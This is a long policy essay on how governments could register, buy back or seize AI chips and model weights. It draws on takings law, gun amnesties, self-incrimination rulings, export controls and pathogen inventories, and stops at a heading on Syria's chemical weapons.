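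The duty to pay is clearest when the government takes ownership of property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a programme that required raisin growers to give part of their crop to a government-backed committee, 47% of it in one year. The court ruled that this was a taking, even though the growers were entitled to a share of any profit left over, and that the same rule applies to movable goods as to land. If a law transferred ownership of AI chips to the state, the state would almost certainly have to pay market value for them.

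The court also said that the government might have achieved much the same result by limiting how many raisins the growers could sell, without automatically owing them anything. Courts judge limits on use under a looser test, from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), and the government usually wins. They consider how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action.

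Forced relocation falls between the two. If officials moved a start-up's servers to a government warehouse and controlled access to them, a court might well treat that as a taking, even if the start-up kept title. If the law only required the start-up to keep its servers in an approved data centre of its choice, the looser test would probably apply. No court seems to have decided such a case about computers.

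The compensation for a move might also be modest. When the government takes property temporarily, courts generally base compensation on its rental value. If 16 H100s earn their owner $10,000 a month and a move puts them out of use for six weeks, the owner loses about $14,000, plus any extra hosting costs. That is far less than the price of 16 H100s in 2025, which Scher and colleagues put at $500,000.

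Monitoring could lead to a separate takings claim. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms. The Court made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections that are a condition of a licence or permit. A government would therefore have a stronger defence if it licensed private data centres before sending in inspectors.

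### Banning possession without paying

A government could also ban possession and pay nothing. The Justice Department did this with bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In December 2018 it declared them machine guns under existing law and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in.

Bump stock owners sued for compensation and lost. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court reasoned that Congress had restricted machine guns long before the owners bought their bump stocks, so they had never had a full right to keep them. The Supreme Court undermined that reasoning in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) when it decided that bump stocks are not machine guns. The reasoning would also apply poorly to chips, because no older law banned possession of an H100.

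A 2018 federal appeals court ruling on gun magazines may be more useful to the government. The court held that New Jersey's ban on magazines holding more than ten rounds was not a taking, because owners could modify their magazines or transfer them to someone who could lawfully own them. A chip law would be easier to defend if it gave owners similar choices, such as selling to an approved data centre or installing licensing firmware.

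The Supreme Court also suggested, in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), that owners of movable goods should expect that new regulations may make those goods worthless. In *Horne* it explained that this applies to regulation and not to physical seizure. Oddly, the government might therefore owe nothing if it made owners switch off their chips for good, but might have to pay if it took the chips and let the owners go on using them remotely.

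This gives a government with a small budget a reason to disable chips rather than collect them, but it would be unwise to rely on it. Permanently disabling a $500,000 cluster takes away nearly everything its owner paid for, and courts might not treat that as ordinary regulation. Owners who expected no payment would also have more reason to hide their chips, whatever the courts later decided.

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms does not protect property, so the Canadian government has no constitutional duty to pay owners for property it takes. Canadian courts generally presume that Parliament meant to compensate them, but Parliament can say otherwise. Canada could therefore cap its buyback budget, pay claims on a first-come, first-served basis, and stop paying while owners still had to give up their guns. An American government that took title to chips would still have to pay late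 claimants after its budget ran out.

### Whether the Defense Production Act could reach chips

The Defense Production Act of 1950, an obvious place to look for authority over chips, gives the president broad powers over American industry. It originally allowed the president to requisition equipment and materials needed for national defence, with compensation, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

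The remaining powers are better suited to new chips than to chips already sold. The president can require companies to prioritise defence contracts, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The government could use these powers to direct Nvidia's future output to approved buyers. But a university that bought its servers in 2023 has no pending order to redirect, and an allocation order that made it hand them over would closely resemble the requisition power that Congress allowed to lapse.

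The Act also forbids hoarding materials that the president has designated as scarce. In 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services used the Act to obtain about 192,000 N95 masks that the FBI had found with an alleged hoarder, and said it would pay the pre-pandemic price. Someone with a warehouse full of unused H100s might be treated similarly. But hoarding means having more than one reasonably needs or holding goods for resale at inflated prices, so it would not normally cover a laboratory that was using its chips.

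The Act has been more useful for gathering information. President Biden used it in an October 2023 order to require anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. This was probably the closest the United States has come to a compulsory register of existing AI chips. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at the 8-bit speed used earlier, so almost no one but the largest companies would have had to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

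The government would therefore probably need a new law to collect chips from smaller owners. Congress could set the compensation rules in that law, subject to the Takings Clause, instead of leaving owners to sue for payment years later.

### How the price affects when owners surrender

Guns can hold their value for decades, while chips lose theirs as better ones appear. A price schedule that works for guns could therefore encourage chip owners to wait.

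Suppose a government gives a start-up 12 months to surrender 16 H100s that are worth $500,000 on the first day. Their market value then falls by $12,500 a month. The start-up earns $10,000 a month from them after costs, or about 86 cents per chip per hour, until it surrenders them. All these figures except the 2025 purchase price are invented. The table compares three price rules, ignoring interest.

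| Price rule | Offer on day 1 | Offer after 12 months | Owner's total if it surrenders on day 1 | Owner's total if it waits 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $620,000 |
| Market value on the day of surrender | $500,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 | $470,000 |
| Higher price that falls by $20,000 a month | $600,000 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $480,000 |

With a fixed price, the start-up gains $10,000 for each month it waits, so it profits most by handing in its chips on the last day. If thousands of owners did the same, they would overwhelm the collection sites. The government would also pay $500,000 for chips worth $350,000. Dealers could buy old clusters at the market price and hand them in at a profit, unless the government paid only for chips whose serial numbers owners had declared at the start.

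Paying market value removes most of the reward for waiting, but how much remains depends on what each owner earns from its chips. A start-up that makes $15,000 a month from them would still gain $2,500 for each month it delayed. The owners with the most profitable uses would therefore wait longest, and under a limit on training, they may be the owners who most worry the government.

The falling price gives the start-up $120,000 more for surrendering on the first day than for waiting a year. But the government has to pay owners who come forward immediately $100,000 more than their chips are worth. Starting at $500,000 would be cheaper, but if the price then fell by $20,000 a month, it would drop below market value at once, and the start-up would get more by selling its chips, perhaps to a smuggler. Paying less than market value could also breach the Takings Clause if the surrender was compulsory.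 It would be safer to guarantee market value and present the extra $100,000 as a shrinking bonus for early surrender.

An owner may also expect the government to extend the deadline, as Canada repeatedly did. A six-month extension would be worth another $60,000 to the start-up under the fixed price but would cost it $15,000 under market value. A price that falls on schedule even if the deadline moves would reduce the harm done by an extension, but it could not reassure owners who hope a court will strike down the law.

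The government could also reduce the reward for waiting by requiring owners to switch off their chips soon after the announcement. The start-up would then earn nothing while it waited, though officials would have to check that the chips were off. This requirement would be harsh if the collection sites were not ready. It seems fairer to set an early deadline for declaring chips, fix each owner's price on the day they declare, and let them use the chips until their collection appointment. Canada separated declaration from collection in this way, and the gap between applications and surrenders in New South Wales shows how quickly a queue can form.

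### Finding a market price after a ban

Market value becomes hard to measure once the government bans most sales. Legal buyers might disappear, pushing the official price down, while smugglers might offer more than before. When calculating compensation, American courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the government's own project. New Zealand's use of prices from before the attack followed a similar principle.

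The government could base payments for chips on resale prices from before the announcement, reduced each month by the rate at which older chips normally lose value. It would need a separate schedule for each chip model. The normal rate is uncertain, because a shortage of new chips can keep old ones expensive. An independent panel could review the schedule every few months, but owners who expected the panel to raise prices would have a reason to wait, as gun owners may have had in New Zealand.

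Cloud companies would probably dispute any price based only on hardware. A data centre earns money from a working combination of chips, cables, cooling and customers, and breaking it up could cost its owner much more than the resale value of the chips. Compensation for a taking usually covers the property but not lost business. This is another reason to leave large clusters where they are and monitor them, as the MIRI draft would.

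No plausible market price would persuade someone running a secret and very profitable training project to comply. A higher price helps mainly with owners who don't want to lose money but have no particular reason to hide.

### Paying for broken chips

New Zealand's three tiers would be easy to copy. For an H100 with a base price of $31,250, an owner would receive about $29,700 if it was nearly new, $21,900 if it was used but worked well, and $7,800 if it was broken. Assessors could run a standard test on each chip instead of judging its condition by eye, which should reduce disputes.

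A flat 25% for broken chips could be too much or too little. Suppose a working H100 now sells for $20,000 and an attempted repair costs $2,000. If 30% of repairs succeed, a broken chip is worth 0.3 × $20,000 − $2,000, or $4,000, to a repair shop. The government would pay more than that, at 25% of $20,000, or $5,000. If 60% of repairs succeed, the chip is worth $10,000 to the shop, and the owner would do better to sell it there. The government could pay more for broken chips that are probably repairable.

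The price for a chip that nobody can repair should be low but not zero. A few hundred dollars might be enough to persuade an owner to send it in instead of throwing it away, which would help officials account for missing serial numbers. If the price were too high, people might import dead chips to sell to the government. Officials could prevent this by paying only for chips that sales or import records show were already in the country.

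Servers can also be worth more in parts than whole, a problem KPMG considered for guns. An owner might remove eight H100s from a server, hand them in at the individual price and sell the rest of the machine to someone who had eight undeclared chips. The government could set one price for a complete server and deduct the value of anything missing. It would then also collect the specialised boards and connectors, which are much of what someone would need to use loose chips.

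## Immunity, safe passage and the line between voluntary and compelled surrender

An owner who bought AI chips lawfully reveals little by declaring them. Someone who bought smuggled chips would have to report a crime, and may have a legal right to refuse, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from forcing people to incriminate themselves. In 1968 this rule severely weakened the first federal gun register, and how Congress fixed it is a useful precedent for a chip law.

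### The register that asked people to confess

The National Firearms Act of 1934 covered machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled shotguns and a few other weapons that Congress associated with gangsters. Anyone who wanted to make or transfer one had to follow strict rules and pay a tax. The Act also required everyone who possessed such a weapon to register it, unless they had made or acquired it in line with those rules. The duty therefore fell mainly on people who had already broken the law. They had to state on the form where they kept the weapon, where they worked and whether they had a felony conviction.

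In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man charged in Texas with possessing an unregistered weapon. The government argued that his offence was different from failing to register, because it punished people for accepting a weapon that no earlier owner had registered. The Court treated the two offences as the same and found that registering would have created a "real and appreciable" risk of prosecution. After the ruling, anyone who properly claimed the privilege against self-incrimination had a full defence to either charge.

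The Court did not strike down the whole register, because a few people, such as someone who had found a lost gun, could register without admitting to a crime. The government asked the Court to preserve the Act by limiting how police and prosecutors could use the information. The Court declined, noting that another tax law gave prosecutors access to some of the related records. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which now runs the register, writes in its history of the law, *National Firearms Act*, that the decision made the 1934 Act "virtually unenforceable".

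A general chip register would probably be legally safer than one limited to illegally exported chips, which would single out people likely to have broken the law, as the 1934 gun register did. The Court contrasted the gun register with reporting duties that apply to the public at large, such as income-tax returns. A law that covered everyone with more than 16 H100s would apply mostly to people who had done nothing wrong. Even a general form could cause trouble if it required an individual to name the seller and say whether he had known that the chips were smuggled.

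The privilege against self-incrimination also applies only when the law compels an answer. If a government only invites holders to come forward, nobody has to incriminate himself, and the terms of the offer are a policy question.

### The 1968 amnesty

Congress rewrote the Act nine months after the decision, in *Public Law 90-618* (1968), the Gun Control Act. The new law required makers, importers and sellers, rather than recipients, to register these weapons. Prosecutors could not use information from an individual's application or registration as evidence against him, "directly or indirectly", for any offence he had committed before or at the time of filing. They could still use it to prosecute him for giving false information. Congress also repealed the law that had opened the related tax records.

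The Act required everyone who already had an unregistered weapon to register it within a 30-day window that closed on 1 December 1968. The same limit applied to the use of the information they provided. Any weapon still unregistered after that date is contraband, according to the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General in *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ National Firearms Registration* (2007). Its holder cannot register it and has to give it up.

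The Supreme Court upheld the new system in *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about people charged with possessing unregistered hand grenades. It held that the Act fully protected people against incriminating themselves over past or present offences. The Court took into account that officials did not, in practice, share the filings with other federal, state or local agencies. It also held that prosecutors did not have to prove specific intent to break the law.

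The permanent part of this system avoids self-incrimination by collecting no information from the holder. That works for a government that only wants to punish the people it catches. It would do little to help a chip authority find undeclared hardware, because a holder who had missed the deadline would have no lawful way to come forward and keep his chips. The 30-day window is the better model because the government asked everyone for the information and was limited in what it could do with the answers.

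But the window may have been too short. About 40 years later, Shea argued in the trade magazine Small Arms Review that it had left many "otherwise innocent Americans" in legal jeopardy. He was campaigning for a new amnesty, but he has a point, because someone who finds an unregistered machine gun in a dead relative's attic today cannot register it, however honest they are.

### Why companies cannot refuse

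Most AI chips belong to companies, and the Supreme Court held in 1906 that American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court considered whether the head of a company could invoke his own privilege to withhold its records.

Randy Braswell ran his business through two small companies he controlled. When a grand jury demanded their records, he argued that handing them over would itself be a form of testimony, because it would show that they existed and that he had them. The Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4. It reasoned that an officer holds company records as the company's agent, so he must produce them even if they incriminate him. The dissenters objected that a person should not lose a constitutional right by working for a company.

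The size of the business makes no difference. The Court had earlier applied the same rule to a law firm with three partners, and a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) quotes a district court that applied it to limited liability companies. A sole proprietor can still claim the privilege if producing his records would incriminate him. A start-up with 20 H100s would therefore have to hand over its inventory, while a freelance engineer with the same chips might not.

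Company officers keep some protection. Prosecutors can tell a jury that the company handed over the records, but not that a particular officer did. The jury may still infer that a senior officer knew what the records contained. The government also cannot make an officer answer incriminating questions aloud unless it grants immunity.

This protection could complicate a chip register, because *Braswell* was about existing records and a register would require a new declaration. The company would have to file the declaration, but an officer might be able to refuse to sign it if doing so would incriminate him. The law could let the company choose someone else to sign, such as an accountant who had counted the chips. This would work poorly if only one person knew where the chips were. The Court noticed the same problem with records and warned that a substitute might be sent on "an unguided search".

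The 1968 limit on evidence protects only "a natural person", so it would not help a company either. Congress could apparently order companies to declare smuggled chips without promising them anything in return. Companies would probably submit few declarations, however, because each one would expose the company to penalties for the original purchase. The government may therefore choose to offer companies immunity in exchange for the information.

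The value of that offer depends on the risk of prosecution. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) observes that the smuggling of American technology to China has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. A smuggler who does not expect to be punished gains nothing from immunity. An amnesty is therefore likely to work better if the authority announces it alongside more inspections or after a few well-publicised prosecutions.

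### What an immunity term has to settle

Suppose an American reseller once shipped 200 H100s abroad without the required licence, and still has 40 undeclared chips in a warehouse. A new law requires it to declare the 40. The reseller's lawyer would have several questions before letting it file.

The most important question is which offences the immunity covers. If it covers only the failure to declare, the reseller will worry that an inspector who comes to count the 40 chips will also ask about the 200 sold earlier. If it covers everything, the government forgives a serious export crime in return for learning about a few servers. A compromise would be to forgive the earlier sale only if the reseller names the buyers and hands over the shipping records, so that the authority learns where all 240 chips went.

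The immunity also has to specify whom it protects. Immunity for the company alone would leave its director open to prosecution, and the director decides whether to file. It might also have to cover the warehouse manager and the clerk who filled in the customs forms. Protecting every employee automatically would make it easier for staff to cooperate, but it could shield someone who ran a smuggling business without the company's knowledge. The law could exclude anyone who hid the offence from the company.

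The weakest limit on use would only stop prosecutors from showing the declaration to a jury. The 1968 Act goes further. Its words "directly or indirectly" also protect the registrant against evidence that investigators find by following up the declaration. An even stronger promise would rule out prosecution for the offence, and the Act allows the government to do this in any later amnesty by granting "immunity from liability".

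Protection against indirect use can make prosecution harder. The majority in *Braswell* noted that prosecutors who grant this kind of immunity bear a "heavy burden" of proving that all their evidence came from an independent source. If they fail, they can lose good evidence. A chip authority could reduce the problem by making a dated, sealed copy of everything it knew about a holder before opening the declaration. It could also keep the officials who read declarations separate from those who build criminal cases.

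A promise of immunity binds only the government that makes it. In *Haynes*, the Supreme Court noted that people who registered a gun under federal law might incriminate themselves under state law. The problem is worse for chips because they cross national borders. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers worth $390 million, and an American amnesty would not have stopped that prosecution. If several countries adopted registers together, they could agree not to use one another's declarations as evidence against the people who made them.

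The 1968 limit protects only the person who files, so investigators could still use a buyer's declaration as evidence against the dealer who supplied him, which is one of the main benefits for them. A dealer who realised this might press his customers to stay silent, or warn them that he would accuse them of knowing all along. If dealers had the same deadline as buyers, they could protect themselves by declaring too, and a dealer who expected his customers to come forward would have a strong reason to do so.

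Dishonest declarations should lose protection, as they do under the 1968 Act. Partial declarations are harder to deal with. If the reseller declares 30 of its 40 chips, the law could withdraw its immunity completely or let it keep immunity for the 30. Withdrawing it completely would be harsh on someone who had made an honest mistake, such as the wrong serial numbers in Canada's gun register, but keeping it for the 30 would invite people to declare their old chips and hide the new ones. A fairer rule would withdraw immunity only for deliberate omissions and give holders a month or two to correct a declaration.

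The 1968 Act protects people against the use of their information for offences committed up to the moment of filing. That was enough for gun owners during the amnesty, because registration made their possession lawful from then on. The same protection would leave a gap in a chip law that required surrender, because holders would still possess illegal chips after declaring them. The law would have to say that they may lawfully keep the chips until the authority collects them.

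### When a disclosure counts as voluntary

Many schemes reward people who come forward before the authority finds them. Because the reward depends on timing, a declaration can count as voluntary even if the law required it.

The US tax authority used such a test in the programmes it ran between 2009 and 2018 for people with undeclared money abroad. Taxpayers who qualified paid the overdue tax and a penalty, and could generally expect to avoid prosecution. Taxpayers could not join if the authority was already examining them, and information about them from another source could also disqualify them.

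American export rules have a similar test for companies that report their own violations to BIS, the export-control agency. A company's disclosure counts in its favour when BIS sets the penalty, unless a US agency has already learned substantially the same facts from someone else and begun an investigation. Disclosure does not give the company immunity, since BIS can still fine it and the Justice Department can still prosecute.

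The exact wording of the test would matter a lot in a chip register. Suppose a manufacturer gives the authority its sales records on 1 March, and the authority writes to every known buyer on 10 March. One company declares its smuggled chips on 20 March, and an investigator opens a file on that company on 5 April.

| To count as voluntary, a disclosure must come before the authority... | Declaration on 20 March |
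|---|---|
| has any record of the chips (1 March) | Too late |
| contacts the holder (10 March) | Too late |
| begins to investigate that holder (5 April) | In time |

Under the strictest test, almost nobody could make a voluntary disclosure, because manufacturers have records of nearly every chip they sell. The second test would punish people for answering the authority's letter, which would defeat the purpose of sending it. The third seems best for a register. A disclosure made after a routine reminder would still count as voluntary, but one made after officials had a specific reason to suspect the holder would not.

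The third test also has a weakness. A holder cannot know whether a secret investigation has begun, so every disclosure is risky. The offshore tax programmes reduced this risk by letting taxpayers ask whether they were eligible before they gave a full account. A chip authority could do the same, provided it promised not to use the question as a lead.

Rewarding whistleblowers would give companies good reason to declare early, before an employee reports them. CNAS wants Congress to create rewards for people who report export violations, modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. CNAS estimates that several smuggling cases in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, so an employee who reported one might receive $20 million to $60 million.

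A company also needs time to find out which restricted chips it has. If it waits until it has checked every serial number, an employee may report the chips first. Under the export rules, a company can file a short initial notice and follow it with a detailed report. A chip register could do the same and treat the date of the notice as the date of disclosure. It would need a deadline for the full report, or companies could file vague notices to protect themselves and never complete them.

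### Repeated and permanent amnesties

The usual objection to an amnesty is that people will expect another. A hypothetical dealer could earn $100,000 from buying chips illegally, with a 40% chance of being caught and fined $300,000. The expected fine is $120,000, so the purchase is not worth the risk. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that an amnesty will come before investigators do, the expected fine falls to $60,000 and he buys the chips. He may well keep his earnings even if he later surrenders the chips.

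A fixed cut-off would remove much of this incentive. The amnesty could cover only chips that the holder acquired before the government announced it, and sales and shipping records would help to check when that was. But if the government moved the cut-off forward with each new amnesty, dealers would learn to ignore it.

American gun law provides more evidence about the drawbacks of refusing to repeat an amnesty than about the drawbacks of repeating one. The 1968 Act lets the government declare further amnesties of up to 90 days each. In 1999, Congress was considering whether to encourage a new amnesty to correct errors in the register. According to Larson, who advocated the idea, ATF gave the House a list of ten disadvantages. ATF still says that the holder of an unregistered weapon cannot register it. Refusing further amnesties has kept the deadline credible for more than half a century,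 but it has also prevented honest latecomers from registering.

In the offshore tax programmes, by contrast, the authority reopened its offer several times and raised the main penalty over time, so people who waited paid more. Foreign banks were handing over more information in the same years, so it is hard to tell whether later participants had been waiting for better terms or had become afraid of being found. Canada's repeated extensions of its gun amnesty are also hard to interpret, because many owners were waiting for a court to rule on the ban.

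None of these cases isolates the effect of repeating an amnesty. The safest inference is that a government which may have to repeat one should make each round less generous than the last.

Australia's firearms amnesty has been permanent since 2021, so there is no deadline for handing in a gun. People can take an unregistered gun to a police station or participating dealer without being prosecuted for having it, but they receive no payment. The amnesty does not protect someone whose illegal gun the police find first.

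Such an amnesty gives people no reason to hurry, but also none to hold out for a better offer. It suits someone who finds a gun in an attic decades after a ban. The equivalent for chips might be an engineer who discovers an undeclared server after his company buys a bankrupt competitor. But a company that knowingly hides a cluster could keep using the chips for years and come forward only when it felt investigators were getting close.

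A chip authority could combine the two approaches. For the first few months, it could give holders who declared their chips full immunity and let them keep the lawful ones. After that, a permanent scheme could protect people who surrendered chips promptly after discovering them. People who surrendered chips they had known about all along would get only a reduced penalty. The late declarations in Illinois suggest that some people would use the permanent scheme.

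### Four kinds of holding

Some owners might voluntarily surrender chips they bought lawfully before a ban. Others might declare smuggled chips during an amnesty or comply only after receiving an order, and the police might seize the rest. The table sets out one way to treat each case, inferred mainly from the gun schemes.

| Holding | What to record | Payment | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
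| Bought lawfully before the ban | Serial numbers, address, proof of purchase | Market value if the state takes the chips | None; the owner may be able to keep them under conditions |
| Smuggled, but declared in time | The same, plus the seller and route, kept apart from criminal files | None, or a small fixed sum | Immunity for the holding; the state takes the chips |
| Surrendered after an individual order | Dates of the order and surrender, and anything missing | Market value for lawful chips, with no bonus for early surrender | No penalty for holding them if the owner met the deadline; earlier offences remain open |
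| Seized | Warrant, location, and everyone who has handled the chips | None, unless a court decides for the owner | Prosecution and possible forfeiture |

Lawful holdings should be the simplest case. When Congress rewrote the gun law in 1968, it treated every weapon on the old register as registered under the new one, according to the statute's text as reproduced by TRAC, a research organisation that collects federal records. Owners did not have to do anything. Canada instead asked owners to register again, and about half of the older entries were not carried over in the first few years. If BIS already had a reliable inventory from a data centre, a new register should import it, and the operator should only have to submit corrections.

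Congress made a similar distinction when it banned civilians from owning new machine guns in 1986. People could keep the ones they had lawfully possessed before 19 May of that year. The exemption depended on proof of which guns were lawful on that date, and a chip ban would need the same proof. Without it, a smuggler could claim that chips bought last week were old stock.

Payment is the main reason to keep declared smuggled chips separate from lawful ones. If the state paid full price for both, smugglers could rely on it to buy their chips. If it paid nothing and offered no immunity, it would receive very few. New Zealand compromised by accepting guns from unlicensed owners without prosecuting or paying them. Under a similar policy for chips, an innocent company that had paid $1 million for smuggled chips would still suffer a large loss, and might hide them to avoid it. The company could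 sue the seller, but would be unlikely to recover its money if the seller had disappeared.

A holder who surrenders 40 chips before receiving an order may tell the authority something it didn't know, while one who surrenders them a week after an order mostly confirms what it suspected. Giving both the same immunity would reward holders for waiting to see whether an order came. Punishing the second holder as severely as someone who ignored the order would give holders no reason to comply.

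Seized chips are evidence, so investigators must be able to show a court who has handled them. Investigators may also have to keep the chips for years, which would rule out the quick destruction or reuse that would suit surrendered chips. Under the 1968 Act, the government may not sell a forfeited weapon at a public sale, but it can destroy the weapon, keep it for official use or pass it to another public body. A chip law would need similar limits, because an auction could put seized servers back on the market.

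Separate records also prevent misleading statistics. ATF seized 3,030 weapons covered by the Act in 2006. According to the Office of the Inspector General, that total combines unregistered weapons from criminal investigations with registered and unregistered ones from inspections of dealers. It is therefore a poor measure of how many owners had failed to register. A chip authority's report that it had collected 10,000 chips would be similarly unclear unless it stated how many were surrendered voluntarily and how many were seized in raids.

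### Moving chips that nobody may lawfully move

A holder who wants to obey can break the law by transporting the item to surrender it. The Gun Control Act made it a crime to transport an unregistered weapon across a state line. Read literally, the Act would cover someone driving to the nearest ATF office to surrender a weapon, if that office was in the next state. Export law creates a similar problem for chips.

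Suppose a Malaysian hosting company buys five second-hand servers, each with eight H100s, from a dealer in Singapore. An auditor later checks the serial numbers and learns that the original exporter lied to US officials about who would receive the servers. The company did not know this when it bought them. US export rules forbid anyone who knows that an item was exported illegally to sell, move, store, use or service it, so on a strict reading the company can now neither run the servers nor move them.

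The company can report the problem to BIS and ask for permission to deal with the servers. Before it moves anything, it should get a written answer that also covers whether it needs permission to send the servers back to the United States. Permission for that journey would not necessarily cover moving them to a warehouse in Singapore, and Malaysian customs might require separate paperwork. Because customers are still using the servers, a well-designed law would let the company keep the machines running for a short, fixed period while it moved those customers elsewhere.

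Safe-passage terms would protect the company from the moment it gave notice. The notice should list the serial numbers of all five servers and 40 chips, say where they are and explain how the company found out. A dated acknowledgement from the authority would then make it lawful to keep the servers in place and would settle any later dispute over whether the company came forward before an investigation began.

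The authority would next approve a route, naming the carrier, the dates and the destination. The driver would carry a copy of the approval so that customs officers who stopped the lorry could tell an approved surrender from an attempt to smuggle the servers out. The approval should expire after the planned journey so that nobody could reuse it for a different load. The 14 days' notice that Scher and colleagues want for chip transfers could be too long for a surrender, since a company that has just admitted to holding $1.25 million of smuggled hardware is an obvious target for thieves.

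Each person who took charge of the servers would sign a custody record and check the numbered seals on the crates. Suppose officials open the crates and find 39 chips, one fewer than expected. If the seals were intact when the carrier handed over the crates, the missing chip was probably never packed. If a seal was broken between the data centre and the airport, investigators would know to examine that part of the journey. Without the record, officials would naturally suspect the company in either case.

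The company should leave with a receipt that lists every chip's serial number and states that it has met its duty to surrender the chips. Once the chips are gone, it may have no other way to prove that it gave them up. American gun owners have to keep their approved registration forms for a similar reason. In the Inspector General's survey, 139 of 299 ATF investigators said they found a mismatch between the register and a dealer's stock always or most of the time, and 133 said the register was at fault that often. The Inspector General found no case of such an error leading to a wrongful prosecution, but an owner without a receipt would depend on officials noticing their own mistake.

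Model weights need different terms because sending a file to the authority creates another copy and may count as supplying it. Someone who finds a prohibited model on a company server should be able to disconnect the machine, report the file's hash and wait for instructions. Officials could then collect the drive under the same kind of custody record, or tell the holder to delete the file and swear that no other copies remain.

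## Can anyone tell whether a declaration is complete?

A receipt for 40 chips proves that a company handed over 40 chips, but not that it had only 40. To judge whether a declaration is complete, an authority has to look for anything the holder left out. A rival state has to do the same in territory it doesn't control. Laboratories, companies and governments have faced this problem with pathogens, chemical weapons and nuclear material. Their experience is probably more relevant to large chip owners than the behaviour of private gun owners.

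### The American pathogen inventory

Until 2002, American law on dangerous pathogens had much the same gap as today's chip controls. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2002) explains that the rules covered laboratories that sent or received any of 42 "select agents", such as anthrax bacteria, but not those that only kept them. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people, and officials worried that the bacteria had come from an American laboratory. In June 2002 Congress ordered everyone with a select agent to notify the government by 10 September. Holders of certain livestock pathogens had until 8 October.

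The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) planned to send a form to about 190,000 facilities and wanted it back even from those with nothing to declare, according to its *Notice of OMB Approval of Data Collection* (2002). Some objected, and CDC conceded that the law did not explicitly require those facilities to reply, but said it needed to know the "potential universe of possessors". If a facility didn't answer, officials would know to follow up, and anyone hiding a pathogen would have to lie in writing. A chip authority could likewise require a reply from every customer in the manufacturers' records, including those who had sold all their chips.

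CDC also wanted the declaration signed, where possible, by someone who did not personally use or hold the agents, according to BIO's *Required Notification of Possession/Non-Possession of Select Agents Deadline*. That makes it harder for one scientist to hide a private collection, though the signer may still have to rely on what the scientist says.

At least 1,653 organisations reported having select agents, according to *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, a rule the Department of Health and Human Services issued in December 2002. The department expected 817 of them to register under the rule. Another 350 did only diagnostic work and were exempt from most of the requirements. The rest presumably came under the Department of Agriculture.

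A diagnostic laboratory that identified a select agent in a patient's sample had seven days to destroy it or transfer it to an eligible facility, and another seven to report what it had done. Other laboratories had to give at least five business days' notice before destroying an agent, which gave officials a chance to object or watch. Violations could cost an individual up to $250,000 and an organisation up to $500,000.

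Existing holders had until 12 November 2003 to obtain a registration certificate, 14 months after the deadline for notifying the government. The pathogen rules required background checks and security plans that a simple chip register would not need, but the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline still looks ambitious by comparison.

Nobody knows how complete the pathogen inventory was. *Pathogen Security* describes an analysis of 727 reports of losses and accidental releases from 2004 to 2010, which included no thefts and only one confirmed loss. This is reassuring about the laboratories that filed reports, but a laboratory that had never declared a pathogen would be unlikely to report losing it. CDC (2008) reports that 324 organisations were on its register by May 2008. That is far fewer than 817, but the difference could be due to laboratories that destroyed or transferred their stocks, or registered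 with the Department of Agriculture instead.

### Smallpox in a storeroom

On 1 July 2014 a scientist found six vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s, in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. Under an international agreement, only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, were supposed to have the virus. Tests showed that the virus in two of the vials could still grow.

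The laboratory belonged to the Food and Drug Administration, part of the same department that ran the pathogen register. Smallpox had been on the list of select agents throughout. There is no sign that anyone hid the vials. They were in boxes with more than 300 others, in a laboratory that had changed agencies in 1972, and everyone seems to have forgotten them. A wider search of the campus that summer found more undeclared material, including a bottle of the poison ricin that was about a century old.

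Penalties and amnesties do little about this kind of omission, because the holder believes the declaration is true. A physical search of every freezer and cupboard, by people who did not rely on the catalogue, might have worked. A company with old servers in storage could make the same mistake, especially after buying a competitor or losing the engineer who kept the inventory.

Forgotten poliovirus is even harder to find. The World Health Organization has asked countries to survey their laboratories, list the poliovirus they hold, and destroy it or move it to a small number of secure facilities. In 2015, an international commission declared one of the three wild types eradicated, which made the work more urgent because a laboratory accident could now bring that type back. But laboratories may also have poliovirus in frozen stool samples that researchers collected to study other diseases in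 places where polio was spreading, and the label on such a sample might mention only rotavirus.

The organisation therefore asks laboratories to consider when and where each sample was collected, as well as its label. National inventories still depend heavily on laboratories' own answers, and countries have had to search again as the rules expanded to cover more types of the virus. A law on model weights could similarly presume that a drive may contain a copy of a prohibited model if it was connected to a cluster while the model was training there. The owner would have to treat the drive that way until someone had checked it.

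### Things that grow back

The American pathogen rules make a distinction that is useful for thinking about AI. HHS covered several toxins only above a specified amount, because it judged that smaller amounts did not pose a severe threat, but it set no such minimum for viruses and bacteria. A laboratory that secretly keeps 1% of its toxin has only that much left, whereas it can regrow its full stock of a virus from one hidden vial.

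Someone who hides 1% of his chips keeps only 1% of the computing power, but someone who hides one copy of a model's weights keeps the whole model and can make more copies. An authority could therefore accept a chip declaration with a small known error, while a declaration of weights that omits one copy may be worthless. Since nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy, declarations of weights are most useful for showing which models exist and who has had access to them.

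### Syria's chemical weapons

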